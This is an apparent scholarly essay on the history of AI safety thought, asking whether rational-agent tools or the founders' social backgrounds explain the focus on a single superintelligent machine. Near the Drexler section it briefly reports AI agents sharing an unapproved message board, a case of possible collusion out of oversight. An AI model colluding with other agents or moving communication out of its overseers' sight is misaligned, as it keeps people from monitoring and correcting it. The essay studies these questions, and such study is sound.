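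Politics as well as evidence influenced which of these views historians chose. According to Nye, in *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views*, hostility to Marxism affected how Americans received Hessen's paper in the 1930s.

### Weimar physics and Bloor's rule

In 1971 the historian Paul Forman applied social explanation to the content of science, which Merton had left alone. He observed that several German physicists publicly gave up strict causality, the principle that earlier events fully determine later ones, in the years after the First World War. They did so before quantum mechanics, developed in 1925 and 1926, gave physicists a strong reason to. Forman argued that educated Germans had turned against mechanical, deterministic science after their country's defeat, and that the physicists were adapting to a hostile public. Critics replied that existing theories of the atom were already in trouble,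 so the physicists also had scientific reasons for doubt. Forman's method of checking whether a change of belief followed new evidence or new social conditions works poorly when both arrive together.

Five years later the Edinburgh sociologist David Bloor attacked historians' common habit of explaining true beliefs by the evidence and false ones by social causes. On that approach, Newton believed in gravitation because he reasoned well and in alchemy because he lived in the seventeenth century. Under Bloor's rule of symmetry, historians must explain both beliefs by the same kinds of cause. A historian who accepts the single-agent picture of AI therefore can't explain its popularity by saying that its founders saw the truth, and one who rejects it can't simply say that they were rich.

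By the time Shapin (1992) reviewed the whole debate in *Discipline and Bounding*, the division between internal and external causes was losing influence. Dalziel (2005), in *Science and Society*, recounts why Shapin thought it a poor division. The two sides never had equal standing, since a historian can write about science without mentioning society, but a history of science that leaves out the science is about something else. Science itself also has a social side. Dalziel imagines a biologist who measures carefully in her laboratory and volunteers at a soup kitchen on weeknights. A strict internalist would study her laboratory work and ignore the soup kitchen, but the laboratory work also involves social facts, such as her training and her standing with colleagues.

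Dalziel thinks Shapin went too far, because the physical world also limits what scientists can believe, more firmly in some subjects than in others. If an astronomer misplaces a planet, observations will soon reveal the error. A seventeenth-century theorist of matter had more freedom, and a writer on superintelligence in 2000 had still more, since there was no such machine to observe. Inherited ideas and social circumstances could therefore both shape beliefs about superintelligence unusually strongly, which makes their effects hard to separate in the early history of AI safety.

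### The problem came with its tools

An internalist might argue that someone who wondered in 2000 what a superintelligent machine would do had few theories with which to describe it. Psychology describes human minds, and most studies of organizations assume human members. Expected-utility theory seemed to apply because it assumes nothing about bodies, emotions or upbringing. Computer scientists had also been learning from their standard textbook, first published in 1995, that artificial intelligence is the study of rational agents.

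Once people described the machine as a rational agent, it followed almost automatically that the research problem was to find the right utility function and make sure the machine kept it. Governments were already part of the environment in this notation, so researchers could leave them out of the problem without disliking sociology or deciding that governments were unimportant.

Some of the best evidence for this account comes from critics of the tools. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) trace a demand for exact specification to the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. Its organizers conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Dobbe and colleagues find a similar assumption in value alignment research, that human values have a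 definite structure for a machine to learn. Engineers who work on dangerous systems often hold instead that safety depends on how machines, people and procedures interact. The paper proposes new vocabulary for AI developers, including "dissent", which has no obvious place in an objective function.

The internalist also has to explain why writers who knew game theory made so little use of it. One possible reason is that a single machine was easier to analyze than ten. This explains the early 2000s better than the following decade, when much of the field was still working on the single-machine case.

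### Founders, funders and familiar harms

The externalist starts with who the people in the movement are. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the philosopher Émile Torres says that nearly everyone who shaped the movement's vision of the future was a white man from Silicon Valley or a university such as Oxford. Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety, now criticizes it and says its literature almost never considers what the future should look like from Indigenous, Islamic, feminist or disabled perspectives.

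The externalist must explain why this background would lead people to imagine one dangerous machine rather than many. The founders' experience of institutions might be the link. People who have succeeded by being clever may assume that power goes to the cleverest, so when they imagine losing power, they imagine a cleverer rival. They may also have had little trouble from institutions. If their banks, universities and courts have always worked, they may overlook what someone who has spent months fighting a benefits office knows, which is that a system can do harm even when every clerk in it is polite and follows the rules. This explanation is plausible, but its supporters would need evidence that such experiences affect how people imagine AI.

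Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru set out the best-known externalist account in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism, which favors radically improving humans through technology, to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Torres and Gebru argue that these movements drive the race to build AGI and descend from early twentieth-century eugenics. Jaiswal (2025) summarizes the paper's evidence as writings by leading figures, investigative reporting on money and links between organizations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. The paper names several billionaires as supporters, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn.

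This evidence can show who belonged to which movement and who paid, but it shows less about why anyone accepted a particular argument. Also, the paper criticizes the ambition to build AGI, which a transhumanist could pursue with one machine or many. Much of the explanation appeals to ideas. Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive is half the picture or less, and that the founders of the AI company DeepMind started it because they believed superintelligence would be the turning point of history. One of them, Shane Legg, had worked with Hutter on the measure of universal intelligence, so he was involved in both the movement and the mathematics. Beliefs like these came from outside mathematics and computer science, but they are not facts about anyone's income or race.

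In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan objects that the acronym treats people who share some premises as if they held a single creed. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it causes deaths. They do share some unusual assumptions, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that citizens should elect their leaders. Brennan adds that the real dispute is about facts, since anybody who thought AI might kill everyone within thirty years would worry about it. That is true, but it doesn't explain why some people came to think so and others did not, which is what a historian wants to know.

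In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examine how the AI safety community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, choose a career on the advice of a related charity, and then write for the forums that recruited her. The study also describes large grants from the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his company went bankrupt in 2022. Ahmed told Hendrix that some professors took the money to get a term off from teaching, without asking what the donors wanted to achieve.

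These mechanisms could well explain why the single-agent picture lasted and spread, but not where it came from, since the paperclip maximizer appeared nineteen years before the Future Fund began making grants. The early organizations had donors too, but to trace the picture's origin to those donors, a historian would have to show that they preferred research on a single machine.

The AI safety community's distance from universities may also have helped the single-agent picture last. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem and escaped academia's problems, but perhaps lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is review by referees from other disciplines, who might have asked why the picture left out firms.

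Finally, externalists point to whose harms the field noticed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition of AI safety, which includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Work on biased hiring software would qualify. They find this definition in tension with how people in the field talk, which is often about catastrophes from future systems. Many early writers would reply that extinction is worse than bias. An externalist can accept that and still suspect that people more easily set aside harms they don't expect to suffer.

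### Where the predictions differ

Both explanations fit a well-off man with mathematical training who writes about one powerful machine, so his case can't help us choose between them. Suppose forty people wrote about AI danger in the early years, and thirty had both the training and the privileged background while six had neither. To compare the explanations, we would have to rely almost entirely on the other four, who had one but not the other.

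The table sets out what each explanation predicts in its pure form.

| Situation | If the tools explain the picture | If social position explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Writers with the same tools but another background | They write about one machine | They write about other dangers |
| Writers with the same background but other tools | They write about markets, states or whatever their tools describe | They write about one machine |
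| The tools change but the members stay | The agenda changes | The agenda stays the same |
| The members change but the tools stay | The agenda stays the same | The agenda changes |
| Topics that writers neglect | Those their tools describe badly | Those that don't threaten people like them |

A historian has to decide what counts as a tool and what counts as a background before looking at the cases. Otherwise neither explanation could be shown to be wrong. Faced with a writer who didn't fit, an internalist could say that he was thinking like an economist without saying so, and an externalist could always find something unusual in his childhood.

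MIRI's turn toward machine learning in 2016 is a small test of what happens when the tools change. The organization stayed much the same, and its new agenda still treated a machine's operators as a single party. This seems to support the externalist, but the usual model in machine learning also has one agent and one reward, so an internalist can reply that the tool that mattered had not changed.

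The wider field is harder to interpret. Over roughly the past decade, language models replaced ideal agents as the usual object of study, and both the number of researchers and the amount of funding grew enormously. Like the physicists in Forman's account, AI researchers met new evidence and new surroundings at about the same time, so dates alone can't show which had what effect. Interest in large groups of AI agents also rose as companies began to run them. A third possible explanation, then, is that researchers may have changed what they studied because the machines changed, which would support Dalziel's point about the physical world.

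The dangers that writers neglected are a sharper test of the two explanations, provided that the dangers compared are of similar size. Biased software for setting bail fits the single-agent model easily, as one program with a badly chosen goal, but few of the founders were likely to suffer from it. Some of them could have lost their jobs in a crash in technology shares, but describing a crash requires many agents. The explanation from ideas therefore predicts that they would write about bail and neglect crashes, and the explanation from social position predicts the opposite. Early writers on superintelligence wrote little about either, probably because both seemed minor next to extinction.

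A war between two automated arsenals would be a better comparison, since it could kill as many people as a hostile machine. Such a war threatened the founders as much as anyone, yet they gave it far less attention than the lone superintelligence. Their social position doesn't readily explain this difference, but their tools might, as might their forecast that the first machine would far surpass every rival.

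The neglect of institutions also extends well beyond the founders. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered infrastructure, politics, the power of large technology companies or people's capacity to act. This suggests that newcomers pick up the neglect as they learn the subject, perhaps from its mathematics or from the community's habits. But Bareis and colleagues searched for phrases such as "existential risk", "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI", which favored papers about a machine out of control and would have missed an economist's paper on price-fixing programs.

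### Rational choice and the Cold War

Several historians would object to the contrast drawn so far between rational-choice tools and society, because these tools have a social history of their own. After the Second World War, the American military paid for much of the research on them, a good deal of it at the RAND Corporation, a California institute that grew out of an air force project. Mathematicians there devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950.

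In *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), Paul Erickson and five coauthors describe how Cold War researchers came to treat rationality as a set of formal rules that a person or a computer could follow without using judgment. With nuclear weapons on both sides, a rule that gave the same answer whoever applied it was more appealing than a tired general's instincts. S. M. Amadae's *Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy* (2003) argues that rational choice theory also gave Western intellectuals a defense of markets and elections against Marxism. Philip Mirowski's *Machine Dreams* (2002) traces how military funding and the computer reshaped economics, and treats von Neumann as the central figure.

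If they are right, the internalist explanation contains an externalist one. A programmer who learned decision theory in 1998 acquired tools that had spread partly because they suited the air force, even if she had never met an officer. If we keep asking why people believed what they did, the answers will keep alternating between ideas and circumstances.

This history gives the critics of AI safety only limited support. The needs of the air force in 1950 are a different social cause from the background of a few writers in Oxford and California fifty years later. The Cold War also explains the spread of the tools better than their invention, since von Neumann published his first paper on games in 1928 and his book with Morgenstern in 1944. And the central problem of the Cold War had two players, so if it had shaped the standard story of AI danger through these tools, that story would be about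 a standoff between two machines.

In the summer of 1948, Olaf Helmer, a philosopher at RAND, was puzzled that his colleagues treated the United States and the Soviet Union as players with utility functions, although each consisted of many people who wanted different things. He asked Kenneth Arrow, a visitor, whether this made sense. Arrow thought that economists had settled the matter and began to write up the answer, but the work led him to his theorem about how hard it is to combine many people's rankings into one. RAND's military strategists had a use for treating a nation as a single agent, yet RAND also employed Arrow, who showed what was wrong with doing so. The Cold War helps explain why Helmer asked the question, but it did not determine Arrow's answer.

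### Does a social cause make a belief false?

Judging whether a belief is true merely by where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Arrow's proof, for example, is valid regardless of who funded his work that summer. Arguments about AI danger are less certain than proofs, and we often rely partly on the judgment of the people who make them, so the origins of these arguments can matter, but only to a limited extent.

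Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a danger is real, and then learn that a group of experts believes in it. If they would be twice as likely to believe in it when it was real as when it wasn't, your estimate should rise to about 46%. Now suppose a sociologist proves that people with their background would believe in the danger whether it was real or not. Their belief is then not evidence either way, so your estimate should return to 30%. It shouldn't fall to zero, because the sociologist has removed a reason for believing in the danger without supplying a reason against it. Any arguments the experts gave still have to be evaluated.

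Bloor's rule also leads to this conclusion, because if social causes explain true beliefs as well as false ones, finding a social cause for a belief can't show whether the belief is true. Bloor also required sociologists to apply their methods to themselves. Critics of AI safety have careers, friends and funders too, and Torres has a personal history with the movement, but these facts don't refute their criticisms.

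In *The Socio-political Roots of Boris Hessen*, Graham notes that nobody at the London congress thought to examine Hessen's social circumstances as Hessen's paper had examined Newton's. Graham did, and found that Hessen, a physicist, was under political pressure and had spent the months before the congress defending Einstein's theory of relativity against crude Marxist attacks. Newton was a useful example for that defense. If physics from a rising merchant class was still good physics, Soviet scientists had no reason to reject relativity because of the society it came from. Likewise, Hessen's own circumstances don't show that he was wrong about Newton.

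The origins of an idea matter more when the dispute is about a research agenda, which can be lopsided even if every belief behind it is true. If a town's safety inspectors all live on a hill, they may be right that fire is the greatest danger but still overlook flooding. The claim that one powerful machine is the basic case of AI danger is partly a claim about what to study first, so it is fair to ask what its proponents were poorly placed to notice. A critic who suspects a gap still has to identify something that was missed, as the economists did when they observed two pricing programs learning to overcharge.

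## Which explanation fits the people who framed the risk differently?

Several people who worked alongside Yudkowsky and Bostrom, or decades before them, described the danger from intelligent machines differently. Some were in the same circles but didn't reason from rational-agent theory, and a few knew the theory but worked outside those circles.

The table covers ten people, including Yudkowsky for comparison. Its last column gives each writer's unit of analysis, defined as whatever the writer would change to prevent the harm. Someone who would correct a machine's goal is counted as studying one agent, and someone who would change the competition between firms is counted as studying many. Hutter and Legg's main work isn't about harm, so their entry gives what their formulas describe.

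| Person | Training | Milieu | Tools | Unit of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Self-taught | Singularity Institute | Expected utility, self-improvement | One machine |
| Hanson | Physics, then social science | Economics department, with a link to Bostrom's institute | Models of firms and growth | An economy |
| Shulman | Philosophy and law | Singularity Institute | Evolutionary and market models | Competing groups of emulations |
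| Bostrom | Philosophy | Oxford | Expected utility, then also evolution and economics | One machine, then also a whole population |
| Wiener | Mathematics | MIT, but outside military research | Feedback and communication | Machines and organizations |
| Drexler | Engineering | Bostrom's institute | Software engineering | A system of AI services |
| Critch | Mathematics | MIRI, then Berkeley | Logic, then bargaining theory | Pairs of programs, then networks of companies |
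| Dafoe | Political science | Bostrom's institute | Theories of conflict and cooperation | States and firms |
| Hutter and Legg | Physics and computer science | Academic computer science | Probability and computability | One agent |

### An economist in the same circle

Hanson is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. He was a research associate at Bostrom's institute, and he and Yudkowsky wrote for the same blog. The book of their debate includes a chapter called "We Agree: Get Froze", about preserving one's body after death in the hope of revival. If belonging to these social circles were enough to produce the single-agent picture, Hanson should have adopted it.

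Instead, he opened the debate by asking readers to imagine they were venture capitalists reviewing a business plan. When he listed the factors that decide how far a winner pulls ahead of its rivals, he used lawnmowers and cell phones as example products.

In a blog comment responding to the list, Yudkowsky accepted every factor on it and added more, including binding agreements between competitors and outside limits on their market share. But he described these as what other people thinking about the subject focus on. He focused mostly on how differently the competitors are built and how quickly each one's output feeds back into its own improvement. So he had thought of treaties and antitrust law, but chose to work on something else.

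Hanson's case supports the explanation from tools, but his outlook may have partly determined which tools he learned. He had studied physics and worked in AI research at Lockheed and NASA before he finished a doctorate in social science in 1997. His essay on an economy of brain emulations had already appeared in 1994. He may have gone into economics because he already found economic questions interesting.

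Shulman worked at the same institute as Yudkowsky, yet he saw the danger in competition between groups of emulations. People don't learn to model wages falling to the price of computing by studying philosophy or law. Shulman's paper cites five works that Hanson wrote or co-wrote, which suggests he learned it from Hanson. His case supports the idea that tools shape what a writer studies, but it also shows that people can pick up a tool from a colleague without formal training. The institute published the paper, so its members evidently didn't object to this kind of work.

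### Bostrom's outsourcers

Bostrom is an especially useful case because we can compare his own papers. A year after describing the paperclip maximizer, he listed "self-enhancing AI with an ill-conceived goal system" in *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) as one of the things that might end the world suddenly. He then set it aside to examine slower disasters that nobody intends.

In one scenario, emulations of human brains compete for work. An emulation that is bad at accounts buys time from a company called Arithmetic-Modules Inc. Later it pays other programs to choose its words and make its decisions. Emulations that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, and rivals gradually push them out. The result could be a rich and technically brilliant society with no conscious beings. In a second scenario, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except dull work,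 because art and friendship no longer help anyone compete.

Even a small advantage is enough for outsourcers to take over. If one emulation in a thousand outsources everything, and this lets its line multiply 10% faster in each generation, outsourcers become the majority after 73 generations. That would take about ten weeks if a generation lasts one day, which is plausible given Bostrom's view that a population of emulations might double in days or less.

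Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that people who value art and friendship would protect them by paying for them. More productive rivals might rob these people, openly or by lobbying for unfair laws. Their descendants might come to want different things. And even if a million people hoped that lives with art and friendship would continue, each would know that one contribution makes almost no difference, and would spend the money on something else. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

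Bostrom suggested taxing outsourcing and subsidizing the lives we value. In the example above, a tax of about 9% on the outsourcers would cancel their advantage. But a country that imposed it would grow more slowly than a neighbor that did not, and competition between countries would replace competition within them. He concluded that only a singleton could control evolution.

Bostrom (2005) explained that term in a separate note, *What is a Singleton?*, published in a journal the following year. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Even a moral code could qualify, if everyone followed it and punished those who did not. He valued singletons mainly because they can solve coordination problems such as arms races, and he thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form. He also saw a risk that a bad singleton would have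 no better-run states to lose people to or copy ideas from, as a badly run state does today.

Bostrom's argument therefore begins with many agents and ends with one. If only a single world power can stop a ruinous competition, that power's goals matter enormously, so the solution brings back the single-agent danger. This may be part of why people who took competition seriously still spent so much time on the goals of one powerful system.

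Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* returns to the same problem and finds more possible solutions. Competition brought about changes as large as the rise of agriculture without anybody choosing them, but a world government, strong cooperation between states or a strong advantage for defenders could each in principle prevent more such changes. Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a stable alliance of leading powers, so only the defenders' advantage is new. A society that keeps its hobbies can survive without a singleton if nobody can conquer it. Bostrom had considered such survivors and was not much comforted, because they would hold a shrinking share of the world's resources while their competitors used up the rest.

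Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains both lines of thought but gives them very unequal space. One of its fifteen chapters deals with multipolar outcomes, in which no single power dominates, and the outsourcers reappear in that chapter. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) gives more space to an earlier chapter, on how one project might get far enough ahead to achieve its goals worldwide. Brundage found the later discussion of society clear but "fairly abstract". For example, Bostrom wanted AI projects to collaborate but did not explain how to get companies in a competitive market to invest in one another. Brundage was then at a center for science policy at Arizona State University, so the explanation from tools would lead us to expect him to notice this gap.

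Bostrom's sex, class and profession stayed the same from 2003 to 2014, so they can't explain why he wrote about one machine one year and a whole population the next. His methods did change between the two essays, but he may have chosen them to suit his question, because both ideas had been in his mind for some time. *Re: The Future of Human Evolution* (Wilson, 2004) quotes a message from SL4, a mailing list for early discussions of superintelligence, in which Bostrom says the evolution essay had been half-written since 2001. Wilson said the essay covered much of what he had been trying to convey.

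### Wiener's machines of flesh and blood

Ten years before his bottle factory example, Wiener had written at length about organizations. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) discusses a review of his work by Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar. Dubarle had imagined a "machine à gouverner", a governing machine that would treat politics as a game and make the state the best-informed player.

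Wiener thought such a machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He feared that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use it to control everyone else, or that politicians would adopt methods as indifferent to people as if a machine had invented them. He thought something like it already existed on both sides of the Cold War, in the groups of men who made policy mechanically with the help of von Neumann's theory of games.

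He then dropped the distinction between machines and organizations. When an organization uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", he argued, it hardly matters that they are made of flesh. He counted bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations as machines too, and said they would give disastrous answers to badly chosen questions, just as a computer that follows instructions literally would. His remedy in both cases was for people to know what they want before asking for it.

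Wiener's case fits the explanation from tools. His cybernetics used the same concepts, messages and feedback, for animals, machines and societies, so it gave him no reason to consider only a single machine. Expected-utility theory can also treat a company as an agent, but it doesn't draw attention to the clerks inside it.

Wiener's social position was also unusual. He had worked on anti-aircraft fire during the Second World War and refused to do military research afterwards. According to the historian Steve Heims, who wrote the introduction to a later edition of Wiener's book, he also avoided government and corporate money that might compromise his independence, and resigned from the National Academy of Sciences. He regularly attended meetings with anthropologists, sociologists and psychiatrists. An externalist could reasonably argue that someone who turns down an army's money finds it easier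 to see the army as a machine. Wiener's case is evidence mainly against the crudest externalist account, in which being a successful male mathematician is enough to make someone overlook institutions.

### Drexler's services

Drexler, an engineer known for his work on building things atom by atom, was a senior research fellow at Bostrom's institute, according to Forethought's profile *Eric Drexler*. He shared drafts of his ideas with the AI safety community from 2016 to 2018. In the finished version, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that researchers had applied an idealized model of human decision-makers to AI without good reason.

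He started from what AI companies were selling, which was services. A translation system takes in text and returns text. Teaching it history and chemistry may improve its translations, but it has no plan for the world and gains nothing by making one. Other systems can do the work of designing it. Drexler's case for rapid progress follows from this:

1. Suppose that advances in AI let people automate every human task, a little at a time.
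2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore let people automate AI research too, a little at a time.

This produces Good's loop without any machine that rewrites itself. Drexler also disputed the assumption that a group of very capable systems would act as one, partly because rational agents can fail to make deals that would benefit them all.

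Drexler's more basic objection is that people can deal with the members of a group separately. A transport minister who asks one AI system to design a bridge can show the design to a competing system and ask what is wrong with it. Anyone who models both systems as a single agent assumes that she can't do this. The argument is good as long as the systems can't collude, and Drexler thought that designers could prevent collusion fairly easily. In 2026, OpenAI agents shared an unapproved message board, which suggests that preventing collusion takes more care than he expected.

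He thought such services could still be dangerous, because bad actors could use them and combinations of services might behave like a dangerous agent without anyone planning it. But he shifted the central question from what an AI system might choose to do to what people might choose to do with it.

Drexler knew the utility axioms and used game theory to argue against the single-agent picture, so knowing the inherited tools did not commit him to it. He drew his alternative from software engineering. Engineers routinely build large programs out of separate parts with limited jobs, and much of his report extends that practice to AI. Changes in the technology also explain part of his case, because by 2016 he could look at real products, which a writer in 2000 could not.

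His colleagues took him seriously but were not convinced. Someone who had discussed the model with him several times called the ideas important in a blog post, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), but remained skeptical about many of the conclusions.

### A political scientist, a mathematician and two outsiders

Dafoe's work on structural risk, with its examples of railway timetables and fears of a first strike, is what one would expect from a political scientist. His influence also shows in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018). The paper discusses an AI system that destroys humanity, but it gives similar weight to coordination failures, such as competition between countries that erodes protections for artificial minds.

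In a footnote they consider two parties who each have an unusually strong reason to harm the other. This could be turned into general advice to "put greater emphasis on attacking each other", but they leave that advice out because nobody would want everyone to follow it. A theorist thinking about only one agent would have no reason to make that point. However, they also suggest that giving one actor enough of a lead to stabilize the world in an emergency might help, which is close to Bostrom's older answer.

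The paper supports the explanation that people's tools shaped how they framed the risk. But an institute that takes on a political scientist has presumably already decided that politics matters, so it may have brought in the tools because of that interest.

Critch changed what he studied, or at least what he emphasized. At MIRI he proved a theorem about programs that cooperate after reading each other's code, and by 2021 he was describing competing companies that use up the world's oxygen. His sex, class and country had not changed, but he had moved to a university with a wider range of colleagues, AI companies had grown, and his 2021 essay used hardly any mathematics. He had been a capable mathematician throughout, so a change of method can't be the whole explanation, and a change of question fits his case better.

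Hutter and Legg matter for the opposite reason, because they arrived at a single agent by another route. Hutter was an academic computer scientist who didn't need the community around Yudkowsky to define AIXI. This suggests that the mathematics of learning and choice can lead people to one agent without much help from that community's habits. Legg is a less clear case because he later moved in the same circles as the founders. But neither man's formula includes the claim that the basic danger is a single machine. They wanted to define intelligence, and anyone defining a property will probably start with one thing that has it.

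### What ten cases can't show

Seven of the ten people seem to fit the explanation from tools very well. Yudkowsky, Hutter and Legg reasoned about ideal agents and wrote about a single agent. Hanson, Shulman, Drexler and Dafoe reasoned about markets, software or states and wrote about many agents. If tools made no difference, a match this close would happen by chance one time in 35.

That calculation isn't meaningful, because the seven people weren't chosen at random. They are well known for how they framed the risk, and anyone choosing cases today knows in advance what each of them wrote. There are also fewer than seven independent cases, because these people influenced one another. Legg was Hutter's doctoral student, and Shulman had read Hanson.

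The match is also partly true by definition, because a market model contains several agents, so people who use one will write about several agents. It would be fairer to judge people's tools by what they had studied beforehand. Dafoe still fits by that measure, but Shulman's studies in philosophy and law and Drexler's in engineering could have led to almost any framing.

People don't get their training at random, either. A child with a computer at home and time to play with it is more likely to study mathematics, and a child whose parents are fighting an eviction may be more likely to study law. If class influences training and training influences what people write, comparing writers with the same training will hide much of the effect of class.

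The most serious weakness is that all ten people are men who worked at institutions in rich Western countries. In 1985 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose observed that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, studies would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Smoking would still cause most of the cancer, but it could not explain why one smoker fell ill and another did not. Similarly, tools may explain the differences among these ten men, while their shared background explains something they have in common. We cannot tell from the table what a group of Nigerian women with computer science degrees would have written in 2000.

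The cases show that the early writers did think about society, contrary to a common impression. Hanson, Bostrom and Shulman had all described dangers from competition by 2010. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), a blog post that also retells the story of the outsourcers, predicts that machines free of any duty to respect human life might defeat those that protect people, and then recycle human settlements for raw materials. It compares the unconstrained machines to Spiegelman's monster, a strand of genetic material that lost most of its length in a laboratory experiment because shorter strands copied themselves faster. The difference to explain is therefore mostly one of emphasis. For example, Bostrom described two disasters within about a year, and the one with the paperclips became famous.

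### A better test

A researcher could replace these hand-picked cases with the whole early literature.

1. Collect every paper, report and long forum essay on catastrophic risk from AI between, say, 1993 and 2014, including those that hardly anyone read.
2. Remove the authors' names, and have two people independently record each text's unit of analysis according to a written rule.
3. Have someone else record each author's training from degrees and theses finished before the text appeared, without seeing the other results.
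4. Compare authors with different training who wrote at about the same time and in the same community.
5. Compare texts by the same author before and after a change of field or employer.

The two readers in the second step would need to agree more often than they would by chance. If each puts 80% of the texts in the single-agent category, they would agree on 68% just by guessing. Agreement on 85% would then be only about half the possible improvement over guessing, so the rule would probably need to be clearer.

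Suppose that 80% of the texts by mathematicians and computer scientists concern a single agent, compared with 40% of those by social scientists. If the gap is just as large among people at the same institute, that supports the explanation from tools. If it nearly disappears, the social scientists were probably writing about other things because they belonged to other communities. Testing the effect of sex, class or country would require adding texts by people outside this circle, such as computer scientists in Asia or Africa who wrote about dangerous machines in the same years.

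Even a complete collection could not show whether tools shape interests or interests lead people to their tools. That would require assigning the tools at random. A research fellowship with more good applicants than places could use a lottery to assign some applicants to an economist as supervisor and others to a computer scientist, then compare what they write about three years later. This would settle the question more cleanly than any record of the founders could, although it would only tell us about present-day newcomers.

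A count of texts would also not show how readers used them. Bostrom's essays of 2003 and 2004 are useful for studying this because they share an author and appeared about a year apart. If computer scientists mostly cited the paperclips in the first essay while economists and biologists cited the outsourcers in the second, the training of the field's readers would help explain its emphasis. The comparison would have to account for the essays' titles. Only the earlier title includes "Artificial Intelligence", so some readers searching for AI may have missed the later essay.
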